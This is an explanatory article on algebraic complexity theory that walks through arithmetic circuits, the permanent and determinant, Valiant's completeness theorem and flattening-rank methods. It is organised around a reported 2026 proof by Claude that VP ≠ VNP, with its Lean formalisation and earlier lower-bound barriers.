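# How Claude's proof that VP ≠ VNP works

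## What are VP and VNP, and why is the permanent the test case?

VP ≠ VNP is a theorem of algebraic complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a polynomial. Roughly, it means that some polynomials with a short description have no short computation. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured it in 1979. On 23 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a proof that an internal research version of its model Claude had found, along with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result, for now, "the most important computational complexity result of the year".

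Most accounts of the theorem focus on one polynomial, the permanent. It looks almost exactly like the determinant, which computers routinely evaluate, but nobody has found a fast way to compute the permanent.

### Arithmetic circuits

An arithmetic circuit is a plan for building a polynomial out of variables and constants. Bläser, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential lower bound via exponential sums*, define it as a network of gates without loops. An input gate holds a variable or a constant. Every other gate takes two results that already exist and either adds or multiplies them, and one last gate, the output, holds the finished polynomial. A result may feed any number of later gates. The size of the circuit is the number of additions and multiplications in it. (Bläser and colleagues count the input gates as well, which at most roughly doubles the figure.)

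A circuit for x² + 2xy + y² can start with two input gates, x and y. Both feed into an addition gate, which computes x + y. Two lines run from that gate to a multiplication gate, which multiplies x + y by itself to give the polynomial. The circuit has size 2 because it uses two operations, whereas computing the expanded form term by term takes six.

The saving comes from reusing intermediate results, and it grows with each squaring. Two more squarings give the eighth power of x + y after a total of four operations. A formula is a circuit that never uses an intermediate result twice, and it needs fifteen operations if it multiplies eight separate copies of x + y. After k squarings the degree is 2ᵏ, so a small circuit can produce a polynomial of very high degree. The definition of VP below excludes such cases.

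Two conventions matter later. The constants come from a field, which is any number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as the rational numbers, the real numbers, or the two-element field, where 1 + 1 = 0. The circuit must also produce the polynomial itself, not just match its values at some inputs. For example, x and x² agree at 0 and 1, but a circuit for one is not a circuit for the other. This requirement makes circuits weaker than computers that manipulate bits, and is one reason the theorem leaves P versus NP open.

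### The determinant and the permanent

To compute the permanent of a square table of numbers, you choose one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, and multiply the chosen entries. The permanent is the sum of these products over all possible choices. The determinant is the same sum, except that a product gets a minus sign if sorting the column numbers of its entries, listed from the top row down, takes an odd number of swaps.

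The table with rows 1 2 and 3 4 has two choices, 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Its permanent is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10, and its determinant is 1·4 − 2·3 = −2.

A table with n rows has n! such products, and for n = 30 that number has 33 digits. The determinant can be computed without listing them all. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged, so one can turn every entry below the diagonal into zero and then multiply the diagonal entries. In the example, subtracting three times the first row from the second gives the rows 1 2 and 0 −2, and 1·(−2) = −2. This method, Gaussian elimination, takes about n³ steps. It uses division, which arithmetic circuits lack, but Fortnow points to an algorithm by Berkowitz that uses only additions and multiplications. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) gives the size of a division-free circuit as about n⁴.

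The trick depends on the determinant's minus signs. If two rows of a table are equal, the products in the determinant cancel in pairs, so the determinant is zero. This is why adding a multiple of one row to another doesn't change the determinant. The permanent has no minus signs, so the paired products add up instead. The row operation above changes the permanent from 10 to −2.

The permanent does allow a more modest shortcut, which Herbert Ryser published in 1963. In the example, the product of the row sums is (1 + 2)(3 + 4) = 21. Expanded, it contains the two products that belong in the permanent, but also 1·3 and 2·4, which each use one column twice. Subtracting those leaves 21 − 3 − 8 = 10. The general formula adds up one term for every set S of columns. To get the term, one sums the entries of each row that lie in S and multiplies these n sums together, with a plus sign if n − |S| is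 even and a minus sign if it is odd. There are 2ⁿ sets of columns, so the formula has a size of about 2ⁿ·n². That is far below n!, but it still slightly more than doubles with each new row. By Naru News's rough count, a 30 × 30 table takes some 970 billion operations this way, against 810,000 for the determinant.

For sixty years no one got below 2ⁿ operations for general matrices. Then *Get Permanent Results Faster by Counting Stars* (Curticapean, 2026) reduced the number to about (2 − 10⁻⁴⁰)ⁿ, answering a question in Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*. Curticapean credits the OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra with the vast majority of the technical work. An accompanying Lean proof establishes a better bound of about 2 to the power 0.999994n, but even with that bound, a matrix needs more than 160,000 rows before the exponent falls by one. Ryser's formula is therefore no longer the fastest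 known method, but the best known running time is still exponential.

None of this proves that the permanent is hard. People may have missed a clever circuit, just as they could have missed elimination. A proof must rule out every small circuit, including those no one has imagined.

### The two classes

Every polynomial has some circuit, so the question of fast or slow only makes sense for a sequence of polynomials, called a polynomial family, such as the permanents of a 1 × 1 table, a 2 × 2 table, and so on. A family is in VP (the V is for Valiant) if the number of variables, the degree, and the size of the smallest circuit for its nth polynomial all stay below some fixed power of n. The determinant is in VP. The circuits for different n can be unrelated, so a proof that a family is outside VP has to allow for a different circuit design at each n.

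VNP contains the families of the form

f(x) = Σ g(x, e), with the sum over all e in {0,1}ᵐ,

where g is in VP and m is at most a fixed power of n. In words: take a polynomial with a small circuit, give it m extra variables, and add up what it yields over all 2ᵐ ways of setting these to 0 or 1. Each term is cheap and there are exponentially many of them. Every VP family f is also in VNP, since one extra bit e and g = e·f give back f. The open question was whether the sum ever buys anything. Orzel, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum*, set it beside P versus NP, which concerns the power of asking whether a suitable 0/1 string exists, where VNP adds up over all strings.

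Ryser's formula shows at once that the permanent fits the pattern. Let the bit eⱼ record whether column j is in the set S. Then the permanent is the sum over e in {0,1}ⁿ of

g(x, e) = (2e₁ − 1)···(2eₙ − 1) × the product over all rows i of (e₁xᵢ₁ + ··· + eₙxᵢₙ).

The factor 2eⱼ − 1 is 1 for a column in the set and −1 for a column outside it, so the product of these factors gives each term its sign. For the table with rows 1 2 and 3 4, the strings 11, 10, 01 and 00 contribute 21, −3, −8 and 0, and the total is 10. The circuit for g has about 2n² operations and its degree is 3n. Both are polynomial in n, so g is in VP.

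### Valiant's completeness theorem

The permanent is only one member of VNP, but it can stand for all of them because of projections. One polynomial is a projection of another if replacing variables of the second with variables or constants turns it into the first. For instance, x² + y is a projection of the 2 × 2 permanent, because the table with rows (x, y) and (1, x) has permanent x·x + y·1. Given a circuit for a polynomial, we can relabel its input gates to get a circuit of the same size for any of its projections.

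Valiant proved in 1979 that, over every field whose characteristic is not two, each VNP family is a projection of permanents that are only polynomially larger. (The characteristic is the number of 1s that must be added together to get 0, or zero if no number of them does.) If the permanent had circuits of polynomial size, everything in VNP would have them too. So over these fields, VP = VNP exactly when the permanent is in VP.

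Orzel and colleagues give a short proof for fields of characteristic zero that shows where the permanent and the determinant differ. It starts from two older facts: the g in the definition of VNP can be a small formula instead of a small circuit, and a formula of size s equals the permanent of a table with s + 1 rows whose entries are variables and constants. Any VNP polynomial is therefore a 0/1 sum of permanents, and the rest of the proof absorbs that sum into one larger permanent, bit by bit.

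Suppose the bit y appears in just one entry of the table. No product uses an entry twice, so the permanent has the form a + by, and its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 2a + b. That is twice its value at y = ½, so writing ½ into the table and doubling the result removes the sum without adding rows. If y appears in two entries, in different rows and columns, the permanent becomes a + by + cy + dy². The sum is now 2a + b + c + d, but doubling the value at ½ gives 2a + b + c + d/2. To correct this, Orzel and colleagues attach three more rows and columns, with entries such as −1, ½ and 3/2 chosen to give every term the right weight. A bit that occurs more than twice can be split into copies, with an auxiliary polynomial that cancels every setting in which the copies disagree, so that no summed bit occurs more than twice. Each step adds a constant number of rows, so the final table has polynomial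 size.

All of these steps also work for the determinant, except the repair for a bit that occurs twice. Orzel and colleagues prove that no fixed number of extra rows is enough for that repair, because a single such sum over an n × n determinant needs a table with at least 2(n − 2) rows. Repeating the repair for many bits turns this doubling into exponential growth. The result shows where the determinant differs from the permanent, even though their formulas look nearly alike. It doesn't prove that VP ≠ VNP, because it rules out only one way of building the reduction.

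### The exception in characteristic two

In a field of characteristic two, 1 + 1 = 0, so −1 = 1. The minus signs in the determinant then make no difference, and the permanent and the determinant are the same polynomial. (In the example, −2 and 10 are both even, so both become 0.) The permanent therefore has small circuits in characteristic two, and a theorem that it needs large ones there would be false.

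The completeness proof uses ½, so it fails over fields where 2 = 0, as it should. Grochow (2017) observes in *Monotone Projection Lower Bounds from Extended Formulation Lower Bounds* that every proof of the permanent's completeness must include a step that fails when 2 = 0, such as dividing by 2, because the permanent is easy to compute modulo 2. Valiant's original proof also includes such a step.

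A statement about all fields requires a different representative from the permanent, usually the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial. The entry xᵢⱼ can be read as a step from point i to point j. Each product in the permanent then describes a way to leave every point once and enter every point once, possibly in several separate loops. The Hamiltonian cycle polynomial keeps only the products that form one closed tour through all n points. For n = 3, two of the six products remain, x₁₂x₂₃x₃₁ and x₁₃x₃₂x₂₁. As Grochow recalls, the family is VNP-complete over every field, including those of characteristic two.

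### Tensors, cuts and flattening rank

Claude's proof draws on a theory by Volker Strassen that deals with tensors rather than polynomials. A tensor of order k is a table of numbers with k indices, so a matrix is a tensor of order 2. Each index is called a leg, and the number of values it can take is the dimension of that leg.

Every tensor is the coefficient table of a polynomial. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, gives each leg its own block of variables, one variable for each value of the index. Each entry of the tensor is then the coefficient of the product of the variables its indices select, one from each block. For the n × n permanent, the blocks are the rows of the matrix, and the tensor has n legs of dimension n, with a 1 wherever all n indices differ and a 0 everywhere else.

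A cut divides the tensor's legs into two groups. Flattening the tensor across the cut turns it into a matrix with a row for each combination of indices from one group and a column for each combination from the other. The rank of this matrix, the number of its linearly independent rows, is the flattening rank across the cut. It equals the smallest number r such that the polynomial is a sum of r products, each a polynomial in one group's variables times a polynomial in the other's.

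A small example has four legs of dimension 2, with indices a, b, c and d. Let the entry be 1 if a = b and c = d, and 0 otherwise. Of the sixteen entries four are 1, at 0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111. The polynomial is

(x₀y₀ + x₁y₁)(z₀w₀ + z₁w₁).

Splitting the legs with a and b on one side and c and d on the other gives a 4 × 4 matrix whose rows are labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. Rows 01 and 10 are zero and rows 00 and 11 are identical, so the rank is 1, as expected, because the polynomial is a product of an a, b part and a c, d part. If a and c are on one side and b and d on the other, an entry is 1 exactly when its row and column labels are equal, so the matrix is the identity and the rank is 4, the largest possible. The remaining even split, with a and d on one side and b and c on the other, also gives rank 4.

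All three of these cuts are balanced, which in Zhou's definition means that one group holds more than a third and at most two thirds of the legs. The cut that separates leg a from the rest is unbalanced and has rank 2 here.

The same construction with m pairs of legs of dimension n, again following Zhou, has flattening rank nᵐ across a cut that separates every pair. With ten pairs of dimension 10, the rank is ten billion. But the polynomial is a product of ten sums of ten terms each, and a circuit of 199 operations computes it. A large flattening rank across one cut is therefore no evidence of a large circuit, because the rank may be 1 across another balanced cut. A lower bound for circuits has to control many cuts at once.

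## What does Claude's paper prove?

Claude's paper, *VP ≠ VNP over every field*, proves Valiant's conjecture by showing that the permanent needs large circuits. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, gives the central theorem in this form: there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every large enough n, an arithmetic circuit for the permanent of an n × n table needs more than

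n^(c · (log n)^(1/3))

operations. Here ^ marks a power and log is the logarithm to base 2, so log 256 = 8. The theorem holds over every field whose characteristic is not two.

Fortnow, in Computational Complexity, writes the same bound as 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), where Ω means "at least some positive constant times" for large enough n. The two forms agree because n = 2^(log n), so raising n to the power (log n)^(1/3) is the same as raising 2 to the power log n · (log n)^(1/3) = (log n)^(4/3).

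This bound implies that the permanent is not in VP. The exponent c · (log n)^(1/3) grows slowly but without limit. For any fixed k, it exceeds k once log n > (k/c)³, and for all such n, circuits of size nᵏ are too small to compute the permanent. Ryser's formula shows that the permanent is in VNP, so the two classes differ.

The theorem covers every large n, which is more than is needed to prove VP ≠ VNP. The permanent would still be outside VP if it had small circuits for most n but required large ones for infinitely many n.

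### The bound in numbers

The letter c stands for some positive number whose value the theorem leaves open. Setting it to one gives a feel for the growth:

| Rows n | Lower bound with c = 1 | The same as a power of 2 | Best known method, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ = 256 | n² | 2¹⁶ | 2^256 |
| 2²⁷ ≈ 134 million | n³ | 2⁸¹ | 2^(134 million) |
| 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | n⁴ | 2^256 | 2^(1.8 × 10¹⁹) |

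The lower bound for a table with 2⁶⁴ rows is about the number of operations the best known method uses on a table with 256 rows. Doubling the number of rows, n, roughly squares the number of operations that method uses. At n = 2²⁷, doubling n multiplies the lower bound by only about 16, compared with 8 for a plain n³.

For small tables, the bound gives nothing new. The permanent depends on all n² entries of the table, and each operation combines at most two results, so any circuit needs at least n² − 1 operations to combine all the entries. With c = 1, the theorem improves on this only for tables with more than 256 rows. With c = 1/10, log n would have to exceed 20³ = 8,000, so the table would need more than 2^8000 rows (a number with 2,409 digits), far more than any computer could store. The theorem describes how the number of operations grows as n tends to infinity.

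The theorem is also compatible with circuits much larger than its lower bound, such as one of superpolynomial size n^(log n). At n = 2²⁷, such a circuit would need 2^729 operations, far fewer than the best known method. The exponent 4/3 comes from how the proof balances its two cases.

Even so, researchers regarded any superpolynomial bound as a large step. Tom Gur, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, said in New Scientist that the result went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had mastered before, according to 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026) in China's Science and Technology Daily.

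The theorem also settles Valiant's original question about the permanent and the determinant. *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024) recounts that in 1979 Valiant also proved that the determinant is complete for a smaller class than VNP, one he meant to capture feasible computation. He then asked whether the permanent of an n × n table can always be written as the determinant of a table that is only polynomially larger and whose entries are variables and constants. Fortnow points out that VP ≠ VNP implies it can't, because the determinant is in VP.

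The bound implies a minimum size for the other table. Suppose the permanent is the determinant of an N × N table. A determinant of that size has a circuit of about N⁴ operations, and relabelling the circuit's inputs gives a circuit for the permanent. So N⁴ must be at least about 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), and N at least about 2^((c/4)(log n)^(4/3)), which is again more than any fixed power of n.

### Characteristic two and approximating circuits

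The permanent has small circuits in characteristic two, so the paper uses the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial there. Faisal reports that the paper proves the same bound for this family over every field.

The Hamiltonian cycle polynomial is in VNP over every field, and the bound shows that it is not in VP over any field. This polynomial alone is therefore enough to prove the title's claim that VP ≠ VNP.

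The bound also applies to circuits that only approximate their polynomial. Such a circuit may use constants that depend on a parameter ε, including 1/ε, and its output must approach the desired polynomial as ε goes to zero. Allowing this can make a computation cheaper. For example, take x²y over the rational numbers, and suppose the only permitted building blocks are cubes of expressions like x + y, multiplied by constants and added up. An exact expression needs three cubes:

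x²y = ((x + y)³ + (y − x)³ − 2y³) / 6.

Two cubes are enough for an approximation:

((x + εy)³ − x³) / 3ε = x²y + εxy² + ε²y³/3.

The last two terms approach zero as ε does, leaving x²y. The formula divides by zero at ε = 0, so the saving exists only in the limit.

A lower bound for approximating circuits is stronger than one for exact circuits, because every exact circuit is also an approximating one. It rules out the possibility that the permanent has no small circuit but is the limit of polynomials that have small circuits.

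### How one hard family makes the permanent hard

A proof of VP ≠ VNP can use any family in VNP whose structure makes a lower bound easier to prove, instead of working with the permanent directly. Valiant's completeness theorem then extends the bound to the permanent.

According to Zhou, the recent separations of VP from VNP, including Anthropic's, use state sums of graphs. A graph is a set of points with edges between some of them. Each point has a block of variables. When every edge is given a label, the labels on a point's edges select one variable from its block. Each labelling contributes the product of its selected variables, and the state sum adds these products over all possible labellings.

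A triangle with the labels 0 and 1 is a small example. Call its edges a, b and c. The state sum is

Σ x_ca · y_ab · z_bc,

with one product for each of the eight ways to choose a, b and c. If each block of four variables forms a 2 × 2 matrix, this is the trace of the product of the three matrices, meaning the sum of the diagonal entries of that product. It is easy to compute by matrix multiplication. A larger graph with m edges has 2ᵐ products, and for a tangled graph there may be no comparable shortcut.

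It is easy to see that such a family is in VNP, as long as only a few edges meet at each point. Treat the labels as the extra 0/1 variables in the definition of VNP. For the point whose edges are c and a, write

(1 − c)(1 − a)x₀₀ + (1 − c)a·x₀₁ + c(1 − a)x₁₀ + ca·x₁₁.

When c and a are 0 or 1, three of the four terms are zero and the correct variable remains. The product of these expressions over all points has a small circuit, and summing it over all labels gives the state sum. The difficult part is proving that no small circuit computes the sum.

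Suppose, then, that a family in VNP with N variables needs circuits of size at least

2^(c(log N)^(4/3)).

By completeness, each member of the family is a projection of a permanent whose table has n = Nᵃ rows, for some fixed number a. A circuit of size s for that permanent therefore yields one of size s for the hard polynomial, so s must be at least as large as the bound above. To express this in terms of n, note that log n = a · log N, or log N = (log n)/a. Substituting gives

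s ≥ 2^(c((log n)/a)^(4/3)) = 2^(c′(log n)^(4/3)), with c′ = c/a^(4/3).

The permanent therefore satisfies a bound of the same form with a smaller constant. For example, if the table has N⁸ rows, then a = 8 and a^(4/3) = 16, so the constant is divided by 16.

A bound that depends only on the logarithm of N loses unusually little in the transfer. Raising N to a fixed power multiplies its logarithm by a constant, so here the loss affects only the constant c′. An exponential bound would lose more. If the hard family needed size 2ᴺ, a permanent with n = N⁸ rows would inherit a bound of only 2^(n^(1/8)), which is 4 when n = 256.

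The argument so far covers only tables whose number of rows is Nᵃ for some N. It extends to other sizes because a smaller permanent is always a projection of a larger one. If we add a row and a column to a table, with a 1 where they cross and zeros everywhere else in them, every product that avoids the 1 is zero, so the permanent stays the same. The permanent of a table with n rows is therefore at least as hard to compute as that of the largest table with Nᵃ rows that fits inside it. For large n, the logarithms of the two sizes are almost equal, so covering every size reduces the constant only slightly further.

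The same steps work for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, which is VNP-complete over every field. Zhou's proof also ends by transferring a superpolynomial bound to the permanent over fields of characteristic other than two, and to the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial over every field.

### How the result was made and checked

Anthropic published the 70-page paper in its formal-math repository on GitHub, a website for sharing code. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, puts the release at 5:43 a.m. Beijing time on 24 November, which was still 23 November in Europe and America. OpenAI published its own proof 3 hours and 47 minutes later. Neither company disclosed how long its model had worked on the problem.

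According to Anthropic's account, which Faisal summarizes, an internal research version of Claude found the result, wrote the paper and produced the Lean proof, and the company's researchers helped improve the presentation. The byline reads "CLAUDE · ANTHROPIC" and includes no person's name. The work was divided differently for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic had released a few days earlier, on which the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude for 41 days, as 新智元 notes.

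The paper builds on decades of human research. 新智元 counts more than a hundred references in it, from a 1918 paper by G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan to work by Valiant, Strassen and Ran Raz. One of the newest of these is a manuscript by OpenAI.

The Lean version has 324 files and about 73,000 lines, or roughly a thousand lines for each page of the paper. Much of the extra length comes from steps that a written proof can leave to an expert reader. The Lean proof has to include them, because Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions and earlier results by explicit rules.

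A formal proof of VP ≠ VNP has three parts. The definitions specify what a circuit is, how to measure its size, and which families belong to VP and VNP. The final statement uses these definitions to express the theorem. The third part is the argument for that statement, and Lean checks every step of it. Faisal reports that a second program then rechecks the work automatically, which matters because Lean is also software. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to claims of Lean-checked proofs that appeared eleven days before the release, mentions a soundness bug in Lean, the kind of error that can let a checker accept an invalid proof.

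Lean cannot check whether the definitions match the ones mathematicians use. Suppose the definition of VP required a low degree but the definition of VNP did not. Then the polynomials x^(2ⁿ) would be in VNP, because squaring x n times computes them, but not in VP, because their degree is too high. Every step of this trivial proof would be valid, so Lean would accept it, and the theorem would still read VP ≠ VNP.

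The definition of computing a polynomial matters in the same way. If a circuit only had to match the polynomial's values, the theorem would be about functions, and over a field as small as the two-element field, circuits could use shortcuts that the paper's definition rules out.

Someone therefore has to compare the definitions and the final statement with the paper. These are a small part of the whole, so checking them takes far less work than following 73,000 lines of argument. Faisal reports that only AI readers had made the comparison at the time of release. The general advice in Xena's guide is that Lean code is an important signal of whether a theorem is correct, but that readers should run some tests before relying on code written by an AI.

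## Why had earlier lower-bound methods stopped short?

Before November 2026, nobody had proved that the permanent needs even n³ operations. The known methods fell into two groups. Some used differences between the permanent and the determinant but could not prove bounds far above n². Others proved superpolynomial bounds, but only for restricted circuits, and many of those bounds also applied to the determinant.

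### The best bounds for the permanent

For decades, nobody had a bound for circuits that grows faster than the simple n² − 1. The first one appears in OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, a collection of results by an internal model. It shows that for n ≥ 2¹⁶, a circuit over the complex numbers needs at least

(n²/144)(log log n − 3)

operations. This overtakes n² only when log log n exceeds 147, so the table must have more than 2^(10^44) rows.

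The proof counts the solutions of equations. The partial derivatives of the polynomial (z₁ᵈ + ··· + z_kᵈ)/d are the powers zᵢ^(d−1), and setting each equal to a nonzero number gives (d − 1)ᵏ solutions. A circuit with q multiplications can be written as q quadratic equations and some linear ones, and by Bézout's theorem such a system has at most 2^q isolated solutions. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen showed in 1983 that if L multiplications are enough for a polynomial, then 3L are enough for all its partial derivatives together. So (d − 1)ᵏ is at most 2^(3L), and L is at least (k/3) log₂(d − 1). For example, when d = 5 and k = 300, the circuit needs at least 200 multiplications.

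To apply this to the permanent, the proof writes constants into part of the table so that the rest splits into independent pieces. OpenAI gives a small example with the rows (u, v, 1, 1), (w, z, 1, 1), (p, q, 2, −2) and (r, s, 2, −2). The permanent of this table is

−8(uz + vw) + 2(ps + qr).

Products that mix the upper and lower variables cancel because the table with rows (1, 1) and (2, −2) has permanent zero. In the full construction, k is proportional to n² and d is somewhat smaller than log n, which gives the log log n factor.

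This method cannot prove a lower bound above (n²/3) log n for the permanent, because the permanent has n² variables and degree n, so k is at most n² and d is at most n. Guo (2026), in *An $n^2\log\log n$ Lower Bound for Permanent Circuits with Valid Division*, comes within a constant factor of this limit. Drawing on an OpenAI manuscript of 24 September 2026, Guo shows that over fields of characteristic zero, circuits for the permanent, even those that may divide, need at least (n²/119,790) log(n/44) multiplications and divisions once n ≥ 1936.

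For formulas, which cannot reuse intermediate results, the best known lower bound was higher. OpenAI's collection and a paper from Anthropic, *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent*, both prove a bound of order n⁴/log n in characteristic zero, up from n³. Both proofs expand the permanent in a small block of entries, so that the coefficients are polynomials in all the other entries. If the block's entries occur s times in a formula, the formula can produce at most 4s + 2 algebraically independent coefficients, meaning ones that satisfy no polynomial equation among themselves.

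In the permanent, a block of a little over 2 log n entries, no two in the same row or column, has on the order of n² independent coefficients, so the formula must use entries from that block on the order of n² times. About n²/(2 log n) such blocks fit into the table without overlapping, so the formula must use entries on the order of n⁴/log n times in total.

This argument can't go much further either. The coefficients involve fewer than n² variables, so each block contributes at most about n². A block of b entries has only 2ᵇ coefficients, so it needs about 2 log n entries to contribute that much. The total is therefore at most on the order of n⁴/log n for any choice of blocks.

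Researchers also studied determinantal complexity, the size N of the smallest table of variables and constants whose determinant is the n × n permanent. In 2025, Orzel and colleagues reported n²/2 as the best known lower bound. Thierry Mignon and Nicolas Ressayre proved this bound using the Hessian, the matrix of all second partial derivatives. Wherever an N × N determinant is zero, its Hessian has rank at most 2N, and substituting variables and constants cannot raise that rank. The permanent is zero at some point where its Hessian has full rank n², so 2N must be at least n². The permanent's Hessian has only n² rows, so this argument cannot give a larger bound.

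Even a superpolynomial lower bound on N would not have been enough to prove VP ≠ VNP. According to OpenAI's survey of earlier work, a polynomial-size circuit converts into a determinant of size n^(c log n) for some constant c. A lower bound on N therefore rules out such circuits only if it exceeds n^(c log n) for every c.

### Superpolynomial bounds for restricted circuits

Much larger bounds exist for weaker kinds of computation. Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that the permanent needs exponential size if the circuit can't subtract or otherwise cancel terms. Ran Raz proved a bound of n^(c log n) for multilinear formulas, in which the two factors of every multiplication use different variables. His bound holds for both the permanent and the determinant, so it doesn't separate them. OpenAI's survey notes that Anuj Dawar and Gregory Wilsenach separated the two, but only for circuits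 that must respect certain symmetries. Such circuits need exponential size to compute the permanent but only polynomial size to compute the determinant.

The strongest recent results concern constant-depth circuits, whose gates may take any number of inputs but in which every path from an input to the output passes through at most a fixed number Δ of multiplication gates. In 2021 Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas proved the first superpolynomial lower bounds for these circuits, over fields of zero or large characteristic. *Low-Depth Algebraic Circuit Lower Bounds over Any Field* (Forbes, 2024) extended the result to every field.

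The hard polynomial in these proofs is one entry of the product of d matrices of size n × n. It is a projection of both the permanent and the determinant of a polynomially larger table, so the bounds carry over to both. For circuits with a single layer of multiplications between two layers of additions, OpenAI's survey gives a lower bound of n^(c√(log n)), or 2^(c(log n)^(3/2)), for the permanent in characteristic zero. That is larger than the bound in Claude's theorem, whose exponent is (log n)^(4/3), but Claude's bound applies to circuits of any depth. The determinant has small circuits when depth is unrestricted, so a bound that also holds for the determinant cannot extend to all circuits.

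A strong enough lower bound for shallow circuits would have proved VP ≠ VNP. Every polynomial of degree d in VP has a circuit with two layers of multiplications and size n^(c√d), so a lower bound whose exponent grows faster than √d would put a polynomial outside VP. As of August 2026, the best exponent proved for two layers was about d^(1/6.85), and only for d up to about log n / log log n, according to *Raise the constant-depth arithmetic exponent*, an entry in an online list of open problems.

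### How the rank method works

The constant-depth bounds use the rank method. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (Garlík, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2026) describes its common form. The method turns each polynomial into a matrix by a linear rule and uses the matrix's rank to measure the polynomial's difficulty. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so if every small piece of a circuit has rank at most R and the target polynomial has rank T, at least T/R pieces must be added to produce the target.

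Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas flatten a tensor into a matrix across a cut. When the factors of a product use different legs, the product's rank is the product of their ranks. Their argument relies on the fact that a matrix with few rows has low rank, no matter how many columns it has.

Suppose the target's flattening is a 64 × 64 matrix of full rank, and each piece of the circuit multiplies a factor with a 4 × 16 matrix by a factor with a 16 × 4 matrix. Each factor has rank at most 4, so each piece has rank at most 16, and at least four pieces are needed to reach rank 64. With many unbalanced factors in each piece, the number of pieces needed becomes very large. Forbes measures this by the relative rank, which is the rank divided by the square root of the number of entries in the matrix. Each factor in this example has relative rank at most 4/8 = 1/2, and each piece at most 1/4.

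The proof must ensure that the factors are unbalanced. It gives the legs on one side of the cut dimension 2ᵏ and those on the other side dimension about 2^(k/√2). A factor with b legs of the first kind and a of the second would be exactly balanced only if b = a/√2, which is impossible for positive whole numbers because √2 is irrational. Small groups of legs are noticeably unbalanced, but the full set can come close to balance. Garlík and colleagues note that the proof needs an estimate of how close a/√2 can get to a whole number.

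An ordinary circuit may also multiply two polynomials that use the same leg. The proof first converts it into one that never does, which multiplies the size by about dᵈ for a polynomial with d legs. This works only while dᵈ is at most a fixed power of n, so d can be at most about log n / log log n, or roughly ten when n = 2⁶⁴. The exponent in the bound also shrinks quickly as the depth increases, until the bound is no longer superpolynomial.

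### Why one cut is not enough

With no limit on depth, a small circuit can have a very high flattening rank. The simplest case is the product of two inner products, the earlier example of a tensor with four legs:

(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)(z₁w₁ + z₂w₂).

A circuit computes this polynomial with seven operations: four multiplications inside the brackets, two additions and one final multiplication. The polynomial's flattening rank is 4 across the cut that separates x and z from y and w, but only 1 across the cut that separates x and y from z and w.

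For vectors of length n, the circuit uses 2n multiplications inside the brackets, 2(n − 1) additions and one final multiplication, a total of 4n − 1 operations. Each bracket gives an n × n matrix of full rank, so there is no imbalance to exploit. The final multiplication multiplies the two ranks, so the rank across the first cut is n². With n = 1,000, 3,999 operations produce a rank of one million.

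Zhou proves how strong a lower bound on circuit size follows from high rank in general. For large Kronecker powers of a tensor with k legs (the tensor multiplied by itself leg by leg, many times), the rank is at most about s^⌊k/2⌋, where s is the circuit size. Products of inner products show that no smaller exponent works for every tensor. So when k is even, a rank of r guarantees only a size of about r^(2/k). If each leg has dimension n, the flattening rank across any cut is at most n^(k/2), so the guaranteed size is at most n, which is about the number of operations a circuit needs just to use all n variables of a leg.

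An obvious repair is to require a high rank across every balanced cut. This fails too, because a circuit can add up pieces that split in different ways. Write x·y for the inner product of x and y, and consider

(x·y)(z·w) + (x·z)(y·w) + (x·w)(y·z).

Each of the three terms has rank 1 across one of the three even cuts, but over the rational numbers their sum has rank n(n + 1)/2 across all three. When n = 100, the rank is 5,050, while a circuit of 12n − 1 = 1,199 operations computes the sum.

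The determinant is an even clearer example. The rows of a 30 × 30 table are the legs, and we cut between the top 15 and the bottom 15. In each term of the determinant, the top rows use 15 columns and the bottom rows use the other 15. The determinant is therefore a sum of products, one for each of the 155,117,520 ways to choose 15 columns from 30. Products for different choices have no terms in common, so the flattening rank is also 155,117,520. Yet a circuit can compute the determinant with about 30⁴ = 810,000 operations.

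The permanent has the same rank, because the minus signs don't affect this count, and the same is true for every other way of dividing the rows. Flattening ranks of this kind therefore cannot separate the permanent from the determinant, even when every cut is considered. Zhou notes that the new proofs of VP ≠ VNP need bounds that control different cuts at once, and that they establish such bounds for state sums of graphs.

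### What the barriers rule out

Some researchers tried to prove that whole classes of methods must fail. Klim Efremenko, Ankit Garg, Rafael Oliveira and Avi Wigderson found limits on what can be proved from matrix ranks about two other measures, tensor rank and Waring rank. Tensor rank is the smallest number of products needed to write a tensor's polynomial as a sum, where each product has one linear factor for each leg. Waring rank is the smallest number of powers of linear expressions needed to write a polynomial as a sum. For example, x²y has Waring rank 3 because it needs three cubes. Garg, Oliveira, Wigderson and Visu Makam later extended the limits to some methods that use the rank of higher-order tensors instead of matrix rank.

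These limits don't depend on any unproved assumption. But as Garlík and colleagues point out, they apply only to tensor rank and Waring rank. They don't rule out using a rank argument as part of a lower bound for circuits.

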